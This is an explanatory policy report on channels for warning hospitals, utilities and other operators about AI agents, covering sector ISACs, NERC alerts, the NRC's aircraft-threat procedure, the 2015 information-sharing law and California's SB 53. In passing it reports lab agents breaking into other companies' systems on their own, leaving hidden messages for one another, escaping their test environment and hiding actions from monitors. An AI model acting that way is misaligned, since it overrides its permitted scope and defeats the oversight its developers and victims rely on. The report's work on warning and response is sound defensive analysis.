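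The US government's newest channel is also for software flaws. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a clearinghouse that AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily (Mayer Brown, 2026). The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Record reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. It coordinates the checking and repair of security holes that AI finds, and according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, it was already receiving reports when it launched. It was set up to handle findings like OpenAI's Artifactory flaws, but a report that agents were leaving one another messages on the server would fall outside its stated purpose.

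## How sector information-sharing centers reach infrastructure operators

A lab that needs to warn several hundred hospitals can reach many of them through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, which the organizations in a sector use to tell one another about threats. Many hospitals already receive security warnings from one. Banks, water utilities and power companies have their own. An ISAC works mainly for its members, who usually pay dues that rise with their size, while a CERT takes reports from almost anyone.

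Sector information-sharing centers go back to a directive that President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies ran most of the country's power, banking and telephone systems, and the government could see little of what attackers did to them. The directive encouraged industry to set up a center, modeled partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that would gather reports, analyze them, remove sensitive details and distribute the results. It described a single center, but industries built their own, starting with the banks in 1999.

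### From one hospital to the others

Suppose the hospital whose pharmacy system is under attack belongs to the health sector's center. It sends the center the address the attack is coming from, the times and a sample of the failed logins. An analyst removes anything that would identify the hospital, then looks for similar reports from other members. The analyst adds advice and a Traffic Light Protocol label, and the center sends the warning by email, through a members' website, or as a data feed that security software can read. Other hospitals can then block the address before the agent attacks them.

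Hospitals report attacks more readily if competitors, patients and lawyers will not learn who was attacked. But the center should not remove every name from reports about AI agents. If a lab reports that its own agent is attacking pharmacies, members need to know which lab it is so they can call and ask it to stop the agent. The center can hide the victim's name and keep the lab's if the lab agrees. If the lab refuses, the center can still relay questions, but someone at the lab then has to be on duty to answer them.

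Warnings can also fail to spread beyond one sector. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a financial-sector center learned of the ILOVEYOU virus in May 2000 hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the agencies concerned. The virus went on to cause billions of dollars in damage. The centers now pass warnings to one another through a national council, so a bank's report is more likely to reach a hospital than it was in 2000. Most centers still have no reason to keep a phone number for reaching an AI lab overnight.

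### Electricity: alerts that require an answer

The power industry's center, the E-ISAC, is part of NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. NERC funds the center through the same charges that fund its other work, which electricity customers ultimately pay, so power companies owe no separate dues. Because NERC can penalize power companies, it keeps the center's staff separate from its enforcement staff. A company can therefore report an intrusion without giving evidence to the people who might fine it. An AI lab would probably want a similar separation before it reported its own failures to a body with regulatory powers.

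NERC also issues formal alerts at three levels.

| Level | What NERC sends | What the recipient owes NERC |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Industry Advisory | Information about a problem | Nothing |
| 2: Recommendation to Industry | Specific steps that NERC recommends | An acknowledgment and a reply, by the dates in the alert |
| 3: Essential Action | Steps that NERC considers essential to the grid, after its board approves the alert | An acknowledgment and a reply, by the dates in the alert |

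Companies must reply to the two higher levels of NERC alert, but they do not have to take the steps an alert describes unless a reliability standard also requires them. A company may answer that it has done nothing, but NERC then at least knows where the weakness is.

On May 20, 2025, NERC issued a Level 3 alert about solar farms, wind farms and batteries, some of which had cut their output unexpectedly when a fault disturbed the grid. NERC had already sent Level 2 alerts on related problems in 2023 and 2024. The new alert gave companies until August 18 to report what they had done about its essential actions. NERC has used the same system for cyberattacks. After intruders hid malware in updates to SolarWinds network software in 2020, NERC asked power companies whether they were exposed, and about a quarter of those that answered had installed the affected software.

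Website owners rarely read the warnings that researchers emailed them. NERC, by contrast, knows which recipients have not acknowledged an alert and can telephone them. No AI company or government agency has a comparable way to check that every hospital has read a warning about an AI agent.

NERC's alerts are too slow for an attack in progress. NERC normally tells government regulators at least five business days before it issues an alert, although it can move faster in extraordinary circumstances, and a Level 3 alert also needs approval from NERC's board. If an AI agent were spreading through power companies' networks on a Saturday, the E-ISAC would have to send its own bulletin immediately, but its members do not have to acknowledge those bulletins. For such an attack, it would make sense to send a short bulletin with a button to confirm receipt, and to phone anyone who had not pressed it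 within the hour.

### Towns and utilities that belong to no center

NERC sends its alerts to companies registered with it, and a local distribution utility with a peak load under 75 megawatts usually does not have to register. Such a utility can still join the E-ISAC and receive its bulletins, but someone on the utility's staff has to read them.

The Multi-State ISAC, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, serves state and local governments, including many that run their own water systems. Membership used to be free, but the center's federal agreement ended on September 30, 2025, and it now charges fees. The towns with the least money are the most likely to drop out, and they are also the least likely to have anyone else watching their networks. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), many local governments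 have fewer than five employees dedicated to security.

The pilot connects OpenAI with the Multi-State ISAC. Local governments will use OpenAI's technology to look for weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. Although the project is about prevention, the staff who run it will presumably get to know each other, so OpenAI would have someone to contact if it later found that one of its agents had entered a county's network.

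In the summer of 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in 30 Minnesota communities. Industrial controllers reachable from the internet were among the most common ways in. *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (Starks, 2026) reports that the sector's center, WaterISAC, has teamed up with the National Rural Water Association, which should help it reach 20,000 of the smallest utilities. The partnership is a sensible way to reach operators who would never join a security organization, because many already know the rural association. However, the 20,000 figure does not show how many utilities would see a warning sent at night.

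Those utilities also heard conflicting accounts of who was attacking them. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, pointed to Iran, and President Trump disputed that. Tom Dobbins, who runs the water center, told Starks that CISA might be more expert on the matter than the president. A utility can take a controller off the internet without knowing who the attacker is. Warnings about AI agents should also put the protective step first, because finding out whose agent it is may take days.

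CISA is the fallback for an operator without a center, but it has become less dependable. An industry source told Axios that staff cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange such intelligence, says CISA has sent fewer alerts because it has less staff and money.

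### The government's plan for an AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

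Seven months later the government was still choosing a design. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described the plan as "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He had several options to consider and no timeline. Cybersecurity Dive reported his concern that industry might create "a separate, parallel group" if the government got the design wrong. A private body called AI-ISAC, which is separate from the government's plan, had launched in October 2025.

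The government's center appears not to have launched as of early December 2026. In the meantime, the White House has created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that launched in July, and a presidential AI task force. The task force has set up subcommittees on coordination with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. On November 12 it discussed ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. It also discussed possible standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. It adopted no rules at the meeting.

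These bodies may end up doing some of the AI-ISAC's work. But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, noted that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA's regional staff already telephone hospitals and water utilities about ransomware, and a new task force would have to borrow those contacts or build its own.

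### Should AI have its own center?

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing center, opposes creating a new one for AI threats. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built a separate center for phishing or any other method. IT-ISAC and other centers already discuss AI threats with their members. Each center knows how its own sector works, so the water sector's center, for example, can tell a utility what a threat means for water systems. IT-ISAC says that nothing prevents the government from sharing any intelligence it has about AI threats through the existing centers today.

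The organization has an obvious interest, since a new center might compete with it for members, but it is right about contacts. A center made up of AI companies would have no list of hospital security staff and would need years to earn the trust the health sector's center already has.

The comparison with phishing is less convincing. IT-ISAC wrote before the summer of 2026, when agents broke into companies' systems without any attacker using them as a tool. Lab staff knew most about what the agents were doing, and they most needed to tell one another how a model behaved, such as that it wrote notes to other agents or kept going after recognizing that a target was real. An analyst at an information-sharing center for water or health would have trouble judging such a report, and competing labs would have little reason to send it there.

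A center for AI companies could collect those reports and check them with people who test models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the companies would likely compare threats and brief the government, and agencies could then quickly alert businesses and infrastructure operators. The center would be the first ISAC for a technology that every sector uses. In July 2026, Anthropic could have used such a center to warn the other organizations testing Mythos 5.

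The best arrangement is probably a small desk for the labs, connected to the existing sector centers. The desk would handle the evidence about models, and the centers would deliver the warnings. The desk could sit inside IT-ISAC if the labs trusted it with information about their failures. Agreeing on who calls the hospitals and who answers when they call back matters more than creating another institution.

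A proposal to treat AI as critical infrastructure could also give the labs a sector of their own and access to more federal services. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. But the purpose would be to protect AI companies from attacks, not to protect a hospital from a danger that comes from an AI company.

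### CISA's playbook for AI security incidents

The government already has instructions for sharing information about AI incidents. In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its program for working with companies. The playbook asks AI developers, providers and organizations that adopt AI to send CISA information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. About 150 specialists helped shape it in two exercises.

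A company that follows the guidance describes how it found the problem, which AI system is affected, what has happened so far, and what technical traces it has. CISA can compare the report with others and work with the supplier on a fix. It can also notify organizations that may be at risk, which is the useful step for the hospital, and publish advice for everyone else.

The playbook is entirely voluntary, however, and it lists what CISA *may* do with a report. The company cannot count on CISA to call the hospital by a certain time, so it should make the call itself if it can. CISA meant to update the playbook regularly. The January 2025 version predates both the Drift thefts and the break-ins by the labs' own agents, and the agency's program had fewer people working on it by the time of those incidents.

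### What the 2015 Act protects

Most sharing through the centers relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, although it has nothing to do with the founding of the agency with the same initials. Before it passed, a company that told others about an attack risked a lawsuit, an antitrust complaint from the government, or the publication of its secrets. The Act removed much of that risk. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the main protections:

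- Companies may exchange information about threats and defenses with each other and with the government without breaking antitrust law.
- They are protected from liability for sharing that follows the Act's rules.
- Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to what they share.

In return, companies have to remove personal information. That could slow down a lab whose best evidence is a transcript in which an agent copied patients' names. The lab would warn the hospital sooner if it immediately sent the name of the stolen account and the address the attack came from, and removed the patients' names from the transcript afterwards.

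The Act also supports Automated Indicator Sharing, a program in which a government server sends technical signs of attack directly to participants' machines. Most of those signs come from government agencies. Automated sharing works for an address that security software can block, but a person has to read a warning such as "this model invents people to pressure programmers."

For a lab, the Act's most important limit is that it covers liability for sharing information about an incident, not for the incident itself. When OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible for the break-in, the Act might have helped OpenAI against a claim that it should not have passed on the technical details, but not against a claim over the break-in. A lawyer who fears a lawsuit over the incident will still be inclined to delay the warning.

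### A model that misbehaves without an attacker

The Act does not mention AI. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. That wording does not require a human attacker. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 took such actions, so the addresses they used and the credentials they stole would very likely count as information that companies may share.

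The Act's coverage is less clear when an agent misuses access that somebody gave it. If the supply company's agent has a valid password for the hospital's ordering system and cancels a week of deliveries, that could be an *unauthorized* effort or a badly done job. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May 2026 raises the same problem, because at first they used passwords that OpenAI had given them. And if a lab finds in a sealed test that a model hides its actions from a monitor, no outside system is under threat. Other labs would want to know, but the lab's lawyers could reasonably doubt that the Act covers the warning.

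Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that Congress should still update them. He also co-wrote a CNAS article arguing that companies cannot tell which AI problems the Act covers, and that this doubt discourages them from cooperating. Experts consulted for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), those experts saw uncertainty over liability as a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

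Most of the amendments under discussion concern attackers. CNAS wants explicit protection for sharing signs of distillation, in which a competitor queries a model repeatedly to train its own. That would help the labs protect their products, but the hospital would benefit more from a clause covering harmful actions by an AI system, whether or not anyone intended them.

### Two lapses and another deadline

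Congress gave the Act a ten-year term. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Two further extensions have kept it in force since, and as of early December 2026 it is due to expire on December 11.

Many members of both parties want a long renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the law's protections through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has blocked any long extension that does not also bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

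People disagree about how much the lapses matter. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that expiry might cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. Daniel's article predicted a sharp decline, but in October 2026, after a year of lapses and short extensions, he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". This is not very surprising, because existing members of sharing groups have contracts and habits that survive a gap of a few weeks.

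He did think that the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more. This fits the labs fairly well, because their lawyers are deciding for the first time whether to allow sharing, under a law that may expire next week. A bank that has exchanged warnings for 25 years can continue through a lapse in the law.

### ANCHOR-CI

The government has also replaced the forum where infrastructure companies and officials met. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which dated from 2006. CISA set up a successor called ANCHOR-CI in July 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Andersen had said earlier that the old council had no explicit focus on cybersecurity, and that the new framework would allow working groups on particular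 topics and give a voice to operators who had no clear place before. A working group on AI agents would fit that plan.

ANCHOR-CI gives companies and officials a place to talk, but only Congress, not an agency, can exempt a company from lawsuits or antitrust law. A lab that described a dangerous agent at an ANCHOR-CI meeting would still depend on the 2015 Act for legal protection, and the Act would not protect it if it had lapsed by then. Even with the Act in force, it would be unclear whether it covered a report about a model that had misbehaved without an attacker. The warning also would not reach the hospital's night clerk unless someone at the meeting had the job of passing it on.

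## How a threatening aircraft is reported to a nuclear power plant

If an airliner turns toward a US nuclear power plant and its pilot stops answering the radio, an officer on duty at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, calls the plant's control room. The operators already know how to check that the call is genuine and what to do if it is. The NRC set up this arrangement after September 11, 2001, when air traffic controllers knew about the hijackings but the military mostly learned of them too late or not at all.

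### What air defense heard on September 11

On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran air traffic control, and NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, defended the airspace. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, used tapes and logs to establish when NORAD's northeastern sector first heard about each plane.

| Flight | Air defense first heard | Crash | Notice |
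|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:38 | 8:46 | Nine minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 9:34, as a missing plane | 9:37 | None of a hijacking; at most two minutes for an unidentified plane near the White House |
| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

The official procedure for a hijacking required a long chain of approvals. A controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the report up to FAA headquarters. A coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command center for a fighter escort, which was only supposed to follow the plane. The command center would ask the defense secretary's office, and the order would travel down through NORAD. The planners had assumed that a hijacked plane would be easy to find and that there would be time for all these steps.

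FAA headquarters knew about American 11 by 8:32 but did not ask the Pentagon for help. Controllers in Boston bypassed the chain of command and tried to reach the military directly. They tried a former fighter base in Atlantic City, not knowing that the military had phased it out. When they reached air defense at 8:38, the person who answered asked whether this was real or an exercise. The call gave the military nine minutes' notice, which was too short. The fighters took off about six minutes after the plane hit the World Trade Center.

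The message about United 175 stopped inside the FAA. A manager in New York tried to tell the regional managers about a second hijacking, but they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed. The Indianapolis controller responsible for American 77 did not know about the other hijackings and thought the plane had crashed. His center reported the lost contact at 9:09 to the FAA's regional office, which took 15 minutes to tell headquarters. Air defense learned of the lost contact by chance when it phoned another control center about American 11. Rutgers Law Review's *Special Section*, a study based on the commission's records, attributes the FAA's silence about these two flights to its preoccupation with American 11 and its loss of radar and radio contact with American 77.

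The FAA's handling of United 93 is harder to excuse because its headquarters knew about the hijacking 29 minutes before the crash. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's national command center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The command center replied that people higher up had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, the command center raised the question with headquarters, where an official answered that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with the flight.

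The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each started a conference call by 9:30, but none included the right people from both the FAA and the military before 10:00. Operators at the Pentagon struggled to find secure phone numbers for the FAA. An FAA representative finally joined the Pentagon's call at 10:17, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

The FAA also gave air defense a false warning. At 9:21, 35 minutes after American 11 had crashed, it reported that the plane was still flying and heading for Washington. Fighters took off from Langley, Virginia, to intercept it. Their orders did not include the target's location or distance, and they flew east over the ocean. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

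Some warnings bypassed the agencies. United Airlines sent its pilots messages warning of cockpit intrusions, and one reached United 93 at 9:24, four minutes before the hijackers attacked. Passengers on that flight then learned about the attacks in New York from phone calls and fought back, and the plane crashed about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

### From radar to the control room

The FAA keeps a recorded conference call, the Domestic Events Network, open around the clock. FAA control centers are on the line and other government agencies monitor it, so a controller who suspects a hijacking no longer has to look for the right phone number.

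The NRC's *Track of Interest*, a procedure from about 2007, describes how a warning gets from NORAD to a plant. NORAD calls the NRC's operations center about a suspicious aircraft. The duty officer records the details, asks enough questions to understand the threat, and decides whether the information is valid. The officer then immediately calls the plant's control room on a dedicated emergency line. If NORAD is on an ordinary phone line, the officer connects the two calls so that NORAD can brief the operators directly. If NORAD is on a secure line or has hung up, the officer passes on the information.

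The officer calls the plant first, then dials all the NRC's senior managers at once and adds the first one who answers to the conference. The officer calls the NRC's chairman next. The officer doesn't need a manager's permission to warn a plant, whereas Cleveland's offer to call an air base failed because the people who had to make the decision were hard to reach.

The procedure includes a sample message about a loaded Boeing 767 cargo plane that has left its flight plan and is not answering controllers. The officer gives an authentication code, the time the NRC heard about the plane, the direction it is coming from and the minutes until it could arrive. The officer also tells the operators that the plant is in the plane's path but that there is no specific intelligence about an attack. This is a good model for an early warning because the operators learn both what the caller knows and what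 is still unknown.

The officer also calls other plants within 100 miles and sends updates to the threatened plant, for example that fighters have the aircraft in sight and are trying to contact the pilot.

### What the plant must have ready

The NRC decided not to make existing plants put up large steel barriers against aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The NRC relied instead on measures to limit the damage, so a plant needs to use whatever warning time it gets. The rule on aircraft warnings, 10 CFR 50.54(hh)(1), was part of the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). The NRC's *Inspection of Procedures and Processes for Responding to Potential Aircraft Threats* (2012) explains what inspectors should expect under each part of the rule.

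Operators verify every warning with the NRC's operations center, no matter who sent it. The preferred method is a code, which must be within easy reach in the control room but available only to people who need it. An operator can also keep the caller on the line and call the NRC on another phone. These checks should make it hard for someone falsely claiming to be from the FAA to trigger an evacuation.

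The plant must stay in continuous communication with whoever sent the warning, not just leave a line open, because operators need fresh information to decide whether to stop, continue or speed up their preparations. If the police or the FAA called first, the plant must also contact the NRC as soon as it practically can. It may end contact with the first caller once the NRC is giving it the same information. If the expected arrival time passes without an impact, the plant must contact the NRC again within five minutes.

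The plant writes loudspeaker announcements in advance to tell staff what the threat is, when it may arrive, whether to shelter or leave, and where particular teams should go. The procedures also list the outside organizations that have to respond, with a main and a backup contact for each, and require the plant to update those organizations regularly.

Operators have a list of steps for each type of aircraft threat to help limit the damage from a crash. They also turn off lights that could help a pilot pick out the plant or a particular building. Staff identify these lights beforehand. If there is no central switch, the plant assigns people to turn them off along set routes.

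The plant moves the people and equipment it would need after a crash away from the main buildings. It also calls in off-duty workers with the necessary skills and sends them to assembly areas away from the likely targets. It must be able to let essential staff and outside responders through its security barriers quickly.

The NRC has kept these requirements while loosening others. Its 2026 rules for advanced reactors contain the same list, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* reports that the agency is moving to drop a separate rule about whether new reactor designs could withstand an airliner crash.

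### Actions decided in advance

The NRC's guide to the rule, Regulatory Guide 1.214, sets out response strategies, but the public cannot read it because it contains sensitive security information. The NRC's public *Glossary of Security Terms for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Roundtree and Chalk, 2017) defines three levels of aircraft threat, which are probably the ones the guide uses. In an earlier bulletin, the NRC (2005) recommended an emergency class for an airliner based on its distance.

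| Threat level | Large aircraft | Small aircraft | Emergency class for an airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | More than 30 minutes away | No credible intelligence that it is more dangerous than its size suggests | Unusual Event |
| Probable | Between 5 and 30 minutes away | Credible intelligence of a greater danger, and between 5 and 30 minutes away | Alert |
| Imminent | Within 5 minutes and changing altitude toward the plant, or already seen from nearby | Credible intelligence of a greater danger, and within 5 minutes | Alert |

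An Unusual Event is the lowest of four emergency classes, and an Alert is the second lowest. Only the threatened plant has to declare either one. Neighboring plants receive the warning but can keep operating.

For a large aircraft, the level depends on observable facts such as distance and altitude. The operators do not need to know whether the pilot is a hijacker, is ill or has a broken radio. Intelligence about the danger matters only for small aircraft, which would otherwise set off far too many alarms.

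The NRC also wanted plants to have a simple tool for deciding how to protect their staff. The tool compares the time people need to leave with the time available, and accounts for night shifts, weekends, bad weather and maintenance periods, when many more workers may be on site. Plants gather and count their staff in an ordinary emergency, but doing so before an aircraft attack could put everybody in a building the plane might hit. The shift supervisor may instead have to open the security gates and get people out, or send them to shelter elsewhere.

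The usual emergency timetable would be too slow on its own. The NRC gives a plant 15 minutes to classify an emergency and another 15 to notify the state and county. An airliner 25 minutes away at the start could arrive before the county heard about it. This is a good reason for the aircraft procedures to have their own contact list.

Plants also have to warn the NRC of an attack, because terrorists might attack several plants at once. In 2005 plants had up to an hour to report an attack, but the NRC asked them to call within about 15 minutes of discovering it, before they had finished assessing it. The caller only had to name the plant, describe the threat briefly and give the emergency class if the plant had already chosen one. The NRC promised to keep its questions short and not to insist on an open line. The 15-minute limit is now compulsory, according to the eCFR's *Notification of physical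 security events*. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes changing the rules on event notifications, so the details may change.

A lab could copy this short first report almost unchanged. Anthropic, for example, could have called its models' victims on the day it identified the incidents, told them which account the model had used and when, and left the explanation for later.

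### How well it works

Nobody has flown an airliner into a US nuclear plant, so the evidence has to come from exercises and inspections. The 2005 bulletin set out a plan for drills at four to six plants, followed by drills at every plant. After that, each plant would practice its emergency response to a terrorist attack at least once every six years.

For the aircraft rule, the NRC told its inspectors to spend about 40 hours at each plant and preferably to watch an exercise, with NRC duty officers helping to supply realistic messages. The inspectors checked whether the control room had enough people to keep talking to the NRC while running the plant, and whether the workers assigned to turn off the lights had other duties at the same time. These checks are useful for a hospital too, since one night clerk cannot stay on the phone while disconnecting a pharmacy system.

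However, a plant could decline the exercise and have inspectors interview its staff and walk through the procedures instead. Staff who know a procedure well may still carry it out too slowly. The results went into restricted reports, so outsiders cannot see how quickly plants reacted or how many had problems. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2024) found no issues with the guide, but it did not test the plants.

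The public evidence therefore shows that the design is sensible, but not that it works. The false report about American 11 is still the best public example of the effects a mistaken warning can have.

### Would it work for AI agents?

The aircraft system is practical because plants have one trusted source to check with, the list of recipients is short (64 sites in 2005), and both sides agree in advance on authentication and on the actions for each level. A similar rule for AI labs, to pause any test whose agents scanned the internal network, would have stopped OpenAI's hacking test in June 2026, whatever the on-call staff thought of the cause.

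AI has nothing like NORAD's radar, which can follow an airliner without the airline's help, and a better phone line will not make labs or their customers report what they see. But a sector's information-sharing center could verify warnings about AI agents, as the NRC verifies warnings about aircraft. A hospital could check any such warning with its sector's center, whoever had sent it. The center would need staff on duty at night, and labs would have to send their warnings to the center as well as the hospital.

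A lab may not know which organization its agent will attack next. The NRC does not always know a plane's target either, so it warns plants in the plane's path and others nearby. An agent's potential targets may be the organizations that use a particular software product or that can be accessed with a set of stolen passwords. When thieves took access tokens from the Drift chatbot in 2025, every company that had connected Drift to its systems was a potential target, and the vendor knew who its customers were.

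A lab that cannot narrow the danger down even that far can still issue a general warning. On September 11 the NRC advised all plants to go to their highest level of security, and they did so promptly, according to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness in Response to Terrorism*. The Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC Issues Regulatory Issue Summary re National Terrorism Advisory System* describes a federal "Elevated Alert" for credible threats whose timing and target are known only in general terms. A lab sending a general warning to hospitals should request small precautions, such as putting a technician on call or closing unused remote connections, because hospitals cannot disconnect their pharmacy systems every time a lab is worried.

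One duty officer can call a few dozen plants but not several thousand hospitals and water utilities. A lab could still keep its call list short by calling the sector centers and the largest cloud hosts instead. Some of these companies can also protect their customers before contacting them, as Salesforce and Salesloft did when they revoked the stolen Drift tokens. NERC's alerts to power companies show that a longer list can work if recipients have to acknowledge the message, though the alerts are slower.

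Licensing is harder to replace. The NRC can make a reactor operator keep codes, write procedures and let inspectors in. Most organizations that an agent might attack have no regulator with that much control over how they respond to a warning, and a small town's water department could not staff a control room around the clock. Even without a license, it could still post a trusted number and a one-page list of actions on the wall, and call that number on a second phone. Labs and cloud hosts could also require customers with powerful agents, by contract, to name someone who answers at night and can revoke the agents' passwords.

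If the target is a nuclear plant, part of the channel already exists. The NRC's rule on cyberattacks, as published by FindLaw, requires the plant to report to the same operations center, which may ask the plant to keep a line open. But the rule puts that duty on the plant, so a lab that noticed the attack first would still have to decide whether to call.

Speed is the biggest problem. Attackers copied Cloudflare's support tickets in just over three minutes, less time than most people would need to verify a call and find a manager. But OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for more than two days, so a phone call on the first morning could have been very useful.

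The list of actions decided in advance is the most valuable part of the design for the fast attacks, because software can carry them out. A company's systems could block an address or suspend an account as soon as they received a digitally signed warning from a sender the company had already approved. Like the NRC's code, the signature would show that the message was genuine. But a genuine message can still be wrong, and the false report about American 11 came from the FAA itself. Automatic responses should therefore be limited to steps that a person can quickly reverse, and the hospital's staff should decide whether to disconnect a pharmacy.

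It is also harder to know when the danger from an agent has passed. A plant's operators know roughly when a plane would reach them, so they can tell when the threat is over. An agent has no arrival time, and another version of it may still be running, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026. A warning about an agent should therefore include the time of the next update and a number to call if the update doesn't come.

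## Reporting laws: what governments must be told, and when

Some governments now require AI labs to report serious incidents, though labs don't need a license as nuclear plants do. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have followed its example, and the European Union has rules of its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these laws. OpenAI did not have to report it to California, and in December the EU was still deciding whether to open a formal investigation.

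### What California requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" involving such a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

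- Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

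A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

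A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule comes closest to requiring a warning, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened. If an agent were about to disable a hospital's pharmacy system and nobody had been harmed yet, the law, read literally, would not require the lab to report within 24 hours unless the model had also deceived the lab. Even then, the lab could comply by telling the police without warning the hospital.

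The report needs to give only the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to say who is in danger or how others could recognize the same attack. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the law from Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Hugging Face could have used the portal in July. But a victim would struggle to explain why an incident qualifies without knowing whose model is attacking, and the office must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's.

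California's public records law does not apply to the reports. The state may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must also give the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary with the names removed. Confidentiality probably makes companies more frank, but it also means that a lab running the same kind of test that led to an incident may first read about that incident in a summary up to a year later.

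### Why the law did not cover OpenAI's incident

Two committees of the State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10, 2026. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, the emergency office's deputy director for homeland security, gave no number. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had said earlier that the state's knowledge of the summer's incidents came from voluntary public disclosure.

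Two of the four kinds don't apply because they require death or bodily injury, and no account of the break-in mentions either. The agents' conduct does fit the definition of a catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and got out of the environment OpenAI had put them in. But nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion. Under this definition, a model could break into one company after another without the state hearing of it, as long as nobody was hurt and no single incident caused more than $1 billion in damage.

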